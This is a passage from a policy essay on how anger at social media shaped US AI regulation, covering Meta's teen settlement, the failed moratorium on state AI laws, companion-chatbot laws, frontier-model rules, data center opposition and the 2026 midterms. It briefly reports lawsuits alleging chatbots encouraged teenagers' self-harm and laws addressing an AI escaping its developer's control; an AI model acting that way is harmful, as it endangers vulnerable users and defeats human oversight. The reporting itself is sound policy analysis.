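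The court approved the settlement on August 26, although many reports from that day say it still needed approval. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, Gonzalez Rogers said at a hearing that she had received the document at 6 a.m. She worried that teenagers would get around the parental controls and that some parents couldn't or wouldn't supervise their children. But she said she wouldn't prolong such a complicated case "for a tweak", and she signed the judgment later that day.

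### Two hours a day

Under the settlement, teenagers get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and only a parent can raise the limit. According to PPC Land, the count resets at midnight and covers all the accounts that Meta can link to the same teenager. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count, so a teenager who has used up the two hours can still watch a long video. The apps also block teenagers from everything except messages and settings between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must hide like counts by default and offer a chronological feed. It has about six months from late August to make most of the changes, and a year to introduce a system for estimating users' ages.

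These limits last for five years, or ten if Meta's main competitors accept similar ones. In that case, the night-time block also grows to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and teenagers get at most one hour a day on each app. A teenager who uses both apps could still spend two hours a day on them, although the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes this as the daily limit dropping to one hour.

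Accounts of the deal also differ on which competitors have to join. Calvert and Meta mention only TikTok and YouTube, but the agreement also includes Snap. All three would have to adopt the time limits and age checks, either by signing a deal with the state, obeying a new law, or acting voluntarily under an outside auditor. Only competitors with annual profits above $10 billion would also have to pay. Snap has never come close to that, which is probably why it often goes unmentioned. If the competitors don't join within ten years, Meta keeps the conditional $5 billion.

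The condition gives the states a financial reason to impose Meta's rules on its competitors. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls it a bounty and reports finding no precedent for it. A month later, TikTok copied the idea in a settlement with Alabama, agreeing to pay $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other states settle too. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the condition in Meta's deal would ever be met, because the competitors weren't part of the case. The parties replied that states were already suing those companies or working on laws that could have the same effect.

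Meta has an obvious interest in holding other companies to the same limits, but its argument that teenagers will just switch apps is reasonable. Researchers interviewed in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) agreed that the deal would work only if Meta's competitors joined.

Critics also think the settlement leaves too much unchanged. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes a Stanford researcher who points out that the settlement does nothing about infinite scroll, and a lawyer who thinks it relies too heavily on parents. According to *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026), New Mexico's attorney general says the settlement omits protections his state had already won at trial. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies, but most of the auditor's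 recommendations aren't binding. Individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits.

Calvert reports a different objection, that the states used an agreement to obtain measures the First Amendment would have stopped them from enacting. For example, Meta agreed to hide likes less than a year after an appeals court blocked California from requiring it. Meta could do so because a company can give up a right that a legislature can't take away. Whether this is a clever solution or a way around the Constitution depends partly on how freely a company can agree when it faces a $200 billion claim.

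### Nearly ten years

The oldest scandal took the longest to settle. The $459 million for complaints about Facebook data appears in the agreement as the "Cambridge Settlement Amount", evidently after Cambridge Analytica. That scandal broke in March 2018, so most states waited more than eight years for a settlement. The child-safety case took five years from the Journal's stories. If a comparable AI settlement took as long as the Cambridge Analytica one, counting from ChatGPT's release, it would come in about 2031. It could come sooner, because lawyers now know which arguments work.

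Downs's theory explains the delay better than the other two. The investigations and lawsuits began while the scandals were fresh and continued after news coverage had faded. But attention came in several bursts rather than one cycle, and the documents Frances Haugen released in 2021 renewed interest in an issue that some commentators had declared over the year before.

State attorneys general could act without Congress because existing state laws banned deceptive and unfair business practices. They could also demand internal documents, and most of them are elected, so a case against an unpopular company helps their careers. Republican and Democratic attorneys general worked together throughout. However, the agreement they won is more limited than a law because it applies to one company, expires after ten years at most and gives nobody a new right to sue. A future competitor with enough teenage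 users could trigger the same conditions as Snap or TikTok can, but the agreement excludes products that are mainly AI chatbots.

The amount of law each complaint produced had little to do with how angry people were about it. After the Russian operation of 2016, senators proposed the Honest Ads Act, which would have made platforms disclose who paid for political ads, but Congress never passed it. Conservatives' anger about censorship led Texas and Florida to restrict content moderation in 2021. The Supreme Court sent both laws back to the lower courts in 2024, and a majority of the justices wrote that the First Amendment generally protects a platform's choices about what to show. Anger about personal data led to a $5 billion fine and a set of state privacy laws. Both parties' concern for children led to the Senate's 91 votes, most of the new state laws on platforms and nearly all of Meta's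 $18 billion.

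## Has that anger shaped American AI law?

Anger at social media has most clearly shaped the laws and lawsuits about children and chatbots. Many of the senators, campaign groups and law firms behind them had already fought the social media companies. The anger also helped defeat a proposed federal ban on state AI laws in July 2025, although states' rights and the music industry mattered too. It had little to do with the rules for the most capable AI models, which came mainly from fears about weapons, hacking and loss of control.

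### A ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Google had argued that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation. The ban could have affected many laws. The Markup cites a Stanford count of 131 AI laws in 43 states since 2016.

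Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate. A budget bill needs only a simple majority there, but its clauses have to concern money, so Republicans rewrote the ban as a condition of funding. States that wanted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure and broadband would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, thought the wording also put $42 billion from an existing broadband programme at risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

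Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who co-sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act, opposed the ban from the start. At the end of June she agreed on a compromise with Cruz that cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on subjects such as children's online safety and people's rights over their own voice and likeness. But the privacy group EPIC (2025) pointed out that a law was exempt only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company could have argued in court that almost any law aimed at AI failed that test.

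Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids". The ban covered AI and "automated decision systems", which arguably include the software that ranks posts on Instagram. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* gives her list of lawsuits that the deal could have weakened, including the states' case against Meta, which the company settled a year later. Cantwell was trying to defeat the deal, and a court might have read the clause more narrowly. But some opponents were evidently trying to protect the fight against social media itself, which they could do without their anger having carried over to AI.

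Blackburn pulled out less than 24 hours after making the deal. She said it "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as Hendrix reports in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (2025). She and Cantwell then proposed removing the ban, and early on July 1 the Senate agreed, 99 to 1.

That margin exaggerates the opposition. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the ban was already doomed when senators voted, and that even Cruz voted to remove it. Thom Tillis, a Republican, cast the only vote to keep it, some time after 4 a.m. Perrigo and Chow cite someone with knowledge of the matter who said Tillis's vote may have been a mistake.

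### Why the ban failed

Blackburn's change of mind may have decided the outcome. Even if all 47 Democrats and their allies voted to remove the ban, they needed four of the 53 Republicans for a majority. Andrews counts four Republican senators, including Blackburn, who had spoken against the ban from the start. If she had kept to the deal and the other three had voted for removal, the vote would have been tied at 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. More Republicans might have rebelled, but Cruz had very few votes to spare.

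Her phrase about "kids, creators, and conservatives" mixes old complaints with new ones. Concern for children was the part of the techlash that both parties shared, and conservatives had accused platforms of silencing them since at least 2018. By "creators" she mainly meant musicians. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which Blackburn praised in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), protects performers from AI imitations of their voices, a threat that would have worried Nashville's music industry even without social media.

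Blackburn also said that Congress shouldn't block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. Both were responses to the social media scandals, and both had stalled. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate. Congress's failure to regulate platforms had become a reason to let states regulate AI, which is probably the clearest effect of the techlash on the vote.

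Many other opponents had reasons unrelated to social media. Seventeen Republican governors objected, as did 37 state attorneys general by Blackburn's count and 40 by Cantwell's, and these officials had an obvious interest in keeping their own powers. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, said on his podcast that he had called Blackburn about removing the ban, which he saw as a threat to states' rights. The Markup reports that Republican dissenters also worried about jobs and deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI).

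Politicians still described the result as a defeat for the technology companies. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, wrote, "This is how you take on big tech!" Three months earlier, a federal judge had struck down a law in her state on children's social media accounts. Such remarks are better evidence of what politicians expected voters to like than of why the ban failed.

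The original ten-year ban would probably have struggled even without the techlash, because Democrats and defenders of states' rights both opposed it. The five-year compromise had a better chance, but it collapsed after campaigners persuaded Blackburn that technology companies would evade its exemptions for children and musicians. The campaigners included 140 mostly left-leaning groups, among them Common Sense Media, which has lobbied for years on children's use of media. People who had watched the companies fight state social media laws in court had good reason to expect similar resistance.

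### The preemption fight since then

Republican leaders tried to use the annual defence bill to override state AI laws in late 2025, but gave up. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. An order can't cancel a state law, so he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with listed laws would lose some broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI rules. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, bars that draft from overriding state laws on child safety.

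The White House evidently learned something from the Senate vote. The original House ban had no special exemption for children's safety, but the White House's framework for Congress, published in March 2026, addressed the issue prominently. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, summarised the framework as "5 Cs", with child safety first, ahead of communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026)). The framework would also leave states their consumer protection and fraud laws, according to the law firm Steptoe.

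Conservative anger at the industry has also worked in favour of preemption. Trump complained in his order that states were making companies build "ideological bias" into AI, and the only state law he named was Colorado's, which requires precautions against discrimination by algorithms used for decisions such as mortgage approvals. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against that law by Elon Musk's company xAI, as reported in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Conservatives had made a similar complaint about hidden political bias at Facebook and Twitter. A Republican who distrusts Silicon Valley could therefore want to keep state AI laws to protect children or override them in defence of free speech.

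In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It proposed setting federal rules for the most advanced models and blocking state laws on the same matters for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* that the draft wouldn't affect state laws on companion chatbots, because it covered only what happens before a company releases a model.

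Opponents raised child safety anyway. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the largest technology companies, said the draft "trades away existing and future child safety" laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If DLA Piper is right, she exaggerated, but her claim suggests that campaigners still thought children were their best argument. More than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption clause (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)).

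Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. According to a statement on Capitol Releases, they had spent seven weeks collecting objections and narrowed the preemption. They had also won over Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on internet policy. The bill was still in committee in September (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)).

That month Cruz was negotiating a separate bill with John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that there was essentially no time left to pass anything before the midterm elections. Congress had still not overridden the states by December 2026. Democrats won the House in November, and Axios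 had expected that in that case they would start from a framework of their own.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had formed what he experienced as a romantic relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and later testified for a California bill, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025.

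SB 243 requires companies to tell people they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was human. Companies must have a procedure for conversations about suicide, including referral to a crisis service, and must keep chatbots from showing minors sexual material. People harmed by a violation can sue. The bill passed the state senate 33 to 3 and the assembly 59 to 1, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

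Some of this comes from the social media fight. A companion chatbot must remind minors every three hours to take a break, much as Instagram already did. Few teenagers used Instagram's reminder, according to the states that sued Meta, so it may not be the most useful feature to copy. The rules on suicide come more from what happened to Setzer and other chatbot users.

The campaigners from the social media fight preferred a different bill. AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots from children unless companies could show that the chatbots weren't foreseeably capable of harm such as encouraging self-harm. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also wrote a bill requiring warning labels on social media. Common Sense Media backed both bills, and they promoted the two at the same press conference (Common Sense Media, 2025).

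Newsom signed the warning-label bill but vetoed AB 1064 because he thought it might amount to a ban on minors using chatbots. Industry groups had made much the same argument in an advertising campaign. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that by then Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project had withdrawn their support for SB 243 because they thought amendments had weakened it, while some industry groups had come to support it as the milder option. The techlash may have helped put chatbots on California's agenda, but its most experienced campaigners did not get the law they wanted.

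Three months later, in January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI, which had been preparing rival ballot measures on children and AI, agreed to support a single one. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said trust was important for the "societal license to be able to operate" (KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*). Lehane blames AI's unpopularity partly on social media, so it makes sense that he would want an ally with a good reputation among parents. Other online safety groups said the measure would protect technology companies from being held accountable, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

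By June 2026, eleven states had passed chatbot laws: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington (Eichen and Leong, in *Chatbot laws*). The list suggests that experience of fighting platforms was not what mattered most. Arkansas, Florida, Mississippi, Ohio and Virginia are not on it, though all five had restricted minors' use of social media. Idaho and Rhode Island are on it, though they were not among the states that had tried hardest to restrict social media. Some states did act on both, including California and New York, which had passed laws in 2024 against personalised feeds for minors.

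The overlap between social media and AI lawmaking is closer in Congress. Senators Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal, Katie Britt, Mark Warner and Chris Murphy introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). All five had already sponsored bills on social media. Hawley proposed a ban on infinite scroll in 2019, Warner co-wrote the Honest Ads Act, and Britt and Murphy had worked together on age limits. The overlap is slightly less significant than it looks, because senators interested in technology tend to sponsor most of the bills about it.

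The GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots for minors and make it a crime for a company's chatbot to engage in sexual conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 for the bill while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched, according to Medill (2026). In PYMNTS's view, lawmakers are keen to act on chatbots because people criticised them for failing to act on social media.

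Critics told The Record that the GUARD Act's broad definition of a chatbot could keep children from using AI for homework, and that adults would have to keep proving their age. Similar arguments about lawful speech and age checks helped NetChoice defeat several state social media laws, so the bill would probably face the same challenge if it passed.

### Lawsuits over defective design

The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI rely on a legal argument that lawyers had developed against social media platforms. Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be responsible for an injury if it could reasonably have designed the product to be safer. Lawyers used this argument to get around Section 230, which generally protects platforms from liability for content posted by others, because a platform designs its own app.

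A federal appeals court accepted the argument in 2021, in a case against Snap. The company's app had a filter that showed how fast the user was moving, and three young men died in a high-speed car crash shortly after one of them opened it. Their parents said the filter encouraged reckless driving. The court held that Section 230 didn't protect Snap because the claim was about Snap's own feature, not anything a user had posted. Lawyers then built the social media addiction cases on the same idea.

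Garcia's lawyers applied the defective-design argument to Character.AI in October 2024. They claimed that the company had designed its characters to seem human and used addictive features to keep her son talking. In May 2025, the judge let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

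The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They said ChatGPT had encouraged their son and that its design was defective. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November.

Many of the lawyers had sued social media companies before. Matthew Bergman, a former asbestos lawyer, founded the Social Media Victims Law Center in 2021, the year of Frances Haugen's disclosures. The firm represented Garcia and helped bring the seven November lawsuits. The Raines hired Jay Edelson, whose firm had helped win $650 million from Facebook over face recognition.

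| Person or group | On social media | On AI |
|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn | Co-sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act | Proposed removing the ban on state AI laws |
| Richard Blumenthal | Co-sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act | Co-sponsored the GUARD Act |
| Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | Wrote California's warning-label law | Wrote AB 1064 |
| Common Sense Media | Campaigned for the warning-label law | Sponsored AB 1064 and opposed the ban on state laws |
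| Social Media Victims Law Center | Sued Meta, Snap and TikTok | Sued Character.AI and OpenAI |
| Edelson's law firm | Sued Facebook over face recognition | Represents the Raines against OpenAI |

Lawyers suing over chatbots need the design argument for a slightly different reason. Section 230 probably doesn't cover what a chatbot writes, but a company can still argue that the First Amendment protects the words, or that software isn't a product. Suing over design, such as a lack of age checks, avoids some of the argument over speech. But design is harder to separate from speech in a chatbot than in a news feed, because a chatbot mostly produces words.

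Without the techlash, families would probably still have sued over these deaths, since product liability law is much older than the internet and the chatbot conversations are powerful evidence. But they would have taken longer to find lawyers with a tested argument. Garcia sued about eight months after her son's death, and the Raines sued about four months after their son's. The main wave of lawsuits over Facebook's design began about 15 years after the site opened to the public.

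The techlash probably had a similar effect on chatbot laws. The deaths gave legislators a reason to act, and years of fighting platforms had already produced sponsors, campaigners and draft rules. I think these mattered more than any general public anger at AI, because legislators in both parties could vote for the bills without deciding whether they liked AI.

### Rules for the most capable models

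California's other major AI law of 2025, SB 53, has a very different origin. It applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and can't punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

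Newsom signed Scott Wiener's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill that Wiener had also written. Groups worried about catastrophic risk had sponsored the earlier bill, and nothing comparable to the Cambridge Analytica scandal or Haugen's documents prompted either bill. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

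Even here, the people and groups involved overlap somewhat with the techlash. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Senate, had also sponsored the state's 2024 law on addictive feeds. Encode AI, a youth-led group that backed SB 53, signed the letter against the Blackburn–Cruz compromise along with Common Sense Media. But the texts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act draw little on social media law, which has never required platforms to report near misses involving weapons.

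Pepper Culpepper's theory of quiet politics explains these laws better than public anger does. It predicts that companies will have a lot of influence over rules that few voters follow, as they did over the rules on frontier models. SB 53 left out much of what the industry had disliked in the vetoed bill, and Anthropic endorsed it. Hochul had the RAISE Act rewritten to resemble SB 53 more closely.

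Security fears also drove federal action in 2026. In June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for officials to review advanced models before release. The order lets the government ask for access up to 30 days before a model's release and expressly creates no licensing requirement. *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* (Urwin, 2026) attributes this modest change of direction to growing worries about cybersecurity and national security.

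In practice the government has gone further. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep technology from foreign rivals, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 article describes these arrangements as, in effect, a licensing system. That is close to what Blumenthal and Hawley wanted in 2023, but it came from an administration that still opposed AI regulation in September (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

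As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the review system, according to The Information. A president trying to please angry voters would presumably want them to know about the system. Public anger could still have made it easier for the administration to act, since few voters were likely to object.

The bills in Congress rest on similar fears. Trahan's office lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control among the dangers that independent auditors would check for (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). It also cites the federal children's privacy law as a model for letting states share in enforcement, but that law dates from 1998, long before the techlash. The Senate draft would give AI developers a "duty of care", a term also used in the Kids Online Safety Act. Lawyers used the term long before that bill, so the overlap is weak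 evidence of borrowing.

### Has the focus on children crowded out other risks?

People who worry most about catastrophic risk have reason to object to the comparison with social media, because politicians who think of AI as the next Facebook will look for harm to children, and Congress has limited time. Stan reports that Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August 2026 recess to focus on child safety legislation. A committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously, while the FRONTIER Act was still in committee two months after its introduction.

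Preemption is a bigger concern than the timetable. Trump's 2025 order exempts state child safety laws from his proposed federal law, but not state laws on catastrophic risk. The June 2026 House draft would have left chatbot laws in place while potentially overriding three state laws on frontier models. It would at least have replaced those three laws with federal rules, which the 2025 ban would not have done. If politicians can satisfy angry parents with an exemption for children, they have less reason to let states regulate anything else.

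The campaign to protect children also helped to protect the frontier laws, which cover risks such as biological weapons. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months after the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws. If the compromise version of the ban had passed, California would have had to choose between enforcing SB 53 and taking the federal money, and other states might not have bothered to pass such laws. Few senators had mentioned catastrophic risk as a reason for their votes. The coalition against the ban cared mostly about children, musicians and states' rights.

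Legislators can also pass both chatbot laws and frontier AI laws. Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier law, and SB 243, its chatbot law, two weeks apart. New York passed a chatbot law and the RAISE Act, a frontier law, in the same year. Far more states have chatbot laws than frontier laws, but that doesn't show that legislators are neglecting frontier AI, because a frontier law in California covers most of the leading American developers and other states gain little by repeating it.

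On the evidence so far, the comparison with social media has helped efforts to limit catastrophic risk more than it has hurt them, mainly because of the 2025 vote. That could change, because supporters of preemption now routinely offer to leave child safety to the states. Once state child safety laws are secure, groups such as Common Sense Media may stop fighting for state laws on other risks.

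## Did hostility to AI move local decisions and the 2026 elections?

Hostility to AI has had its most visible effect on data centers, the computer facilities where companies train and run AI models. Local opposition has stopped or delayed dozens of them, and on November 3, 2026, voters decided against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. AI probably had only a small effect on the congressional elections held the same day, although candidates of both parties campaigned on it. Many people would probably have opposed data centers even without any earlier anger at social media, because most of the complaints concern electricity bills, water and noise.

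### Seven in ten against

In March 2026 Gallup asked Americans whether they would favour or oppose a data center in their area "to support artificial intelligence". Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly so. Only 7% were strongly in favour.

An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey completed the same month found only 49% opposed. Gallup's question mentions AI, which may have put some people off, and nearly all its respondents picked a side. By the summer, opposition in Annenberg's survey had risen to 61%. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, a survey of more than 3,200 adults, found 65% opposed.

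Annenberg's figures suggest that people turned against data centers without turning further against AI. Opposition to data centers rose by 12 points, while the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country barely moved and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. Existing hostility to AI may have made people quicker to object, but the rise must have had another cause, most likely an increase in the number of projects and the news about them.

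### Blocked, delayed or cancelled

Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, publishes the most widely quoted figures on disrupted projects. The table combines figures from its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, its latest report, *Q1 2026* (2026), The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026), and Fortune (2026).

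| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Active opposition groups |
|---|---|---|
| First report, covering about two years | $64 billion | 142 |
| All of 2025 | $156 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | About $130 billion | 833 |

The $130 billion of projects described as blocked in The Online Citizen's headline includes delayed projects, which may still go ahead. In the first report, delays made up $46 billion of the $64 billion. Companies also proposed far more data centers over this period, so the totals would have grown even if projects had not become more unpopular. The number of affected projects, at least 75 in early 2026, is easier to interpret than their value.

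Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, counted only projects that developers cancelled after local opposition. It found at least 25 in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. Both counts rose steeply, but Heatmap's better measures how many data centers opponents have stopped.

Some governments have halted construction more broadly. New York introduced a one-year pause in July 2026. In November, voters in Edgewater, Florida, added a ban to the city's charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, placed conditions on large data centers seeking tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

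A record of 40 out of 41 probably overstates national feeling, because measures tend to reach the ballot where residents are already fighting a project. Still, investors took the results seriously. Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the country's planned growth in data center capacity.

### Bills, water and noise

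The reasons residents give are mostly local. Data Center Watch's first report lists higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Bills can rise because a large data center can use as much electricity as 100,000 homes, and the utility may have to build power lines and plants to supply it. Unless regulators make the data center pay for them, the utility spreads much of the cost across all its customers. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune, said the cost of such improvements "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility".

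Other large projects provoke similar fights. By the end of 2024, researchers at Columbia University's Sabin Center had found severe local restrictions on wind or solar farms in more than 450 counties and towns. Opponents of these farms also cite property values and the landscape, and few have a long-standing grudge against solar companies, so communities can evidently organise, pack public meetings and pass bans without a techlash.

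But data centers are much less popular than solar farms. In a 2023 poll by The Washington Post and the University of Maryland, about three-quarters of Americans said they would be comfortable with a solar farm in their community. Anger at technology companies could explain part of the difference, but so could the fact that solar farms produce electricity while data centers use it.

The timing suggests that anger at social media wasn't the main cause of local opposition to data centers. Facebook, Google and Amazon built data centers throughout the techlash, and according to the University of Virginia, public opinion on them, where it existed, was largely welcoming until recently. If anger at Facebook had been enough, towns should have been fighting its data centers in 2018.

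This also appears to be more than a dispute between neighbours. Annenberg found the most opposition among younger adults, who are less likely to own homes and so have less reason to worry about property values. They are also the most negative about AI's effect on society. Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, so residents may not know which company will use the building. Residents can't be punishing Meta if they don't know it is involved, but the secrecy gives them another reason to distrust the industry, much as Facebook users resented what they had never agreed to.

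Distrust probably matters most when a developer tries to persuade residents. They are less likely to believe that a company will pay for its own power lines if they already think technology companies break their promises. Researchers could test this by comparing similar projects from Meta and from little-known developers. If Meta's projects met more resistance among residents who knew the company was behind them, that would be good evidence that its reputation had carried over.

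### What the candidates ran on

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. With a few races uncalled, they had 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). WilmerHale describes AI as a "newly prominent issue" and says candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots.

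Democrats used the issue more. They ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers in over 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to the analysis Semafor cites. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, just behind foreign policy. The party's House campaign committee suggested messages that mentioned AI or data centers in almost half the key battleground races. Many of the messages attacked Republicans for backing $80 billion in tax breaks for data center developers. One advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction.

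Several of the most prominent winners had campaigned against data centers. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), Gina Hinojosa unseated Texas Governor Greg Abbott after calling for an immediate moratorium, and Sherrod Brown beat Ohio Senator Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

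Republicans were in a more awkward position because their president disagreed with many of their voters. In September Trump complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*). Yet a super PAC that Trump backed attacked Democrats for their links to data centers. (A super PAC is a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

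### What the money bought

AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the elections by Gage's count, or $79 million according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Groups that wanted light regulation spent $27.9 million of Gage's total, and their opponents spent $44.4 million.

| Group | Main donors | Aim | Competitive general-election races |
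|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost all three |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for the most capable models | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make AI money politically toxic | Every candidate they targeted lost |

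Support for regulation came from within the industry as well as from the public. Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, though *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated the money couldn't be used on elections. Facebook had likewise run national advertisements in favour of updated internet regulations during the techlash.

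The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry gained little from its spending.

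Both networks then became much more cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge, who thinks the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. That may be right, but super PACs have another reason to prefer safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the cryptocurrency industry's main group spreads money among likely winners to reward its allies and improve its record. The group's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

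Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, by Stan's figures, supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, the most it spent on any competitive race in the general election. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The candidates the network backed in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost.

Party seems to have mattered much more than AI in these results. Public First's Democratic winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, but four of the Republicans it supported lost despite taking the same side on AI. In one Florida district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat a Republican backed by Public First. If voters had based their choice on AI, the Republican might well have won.

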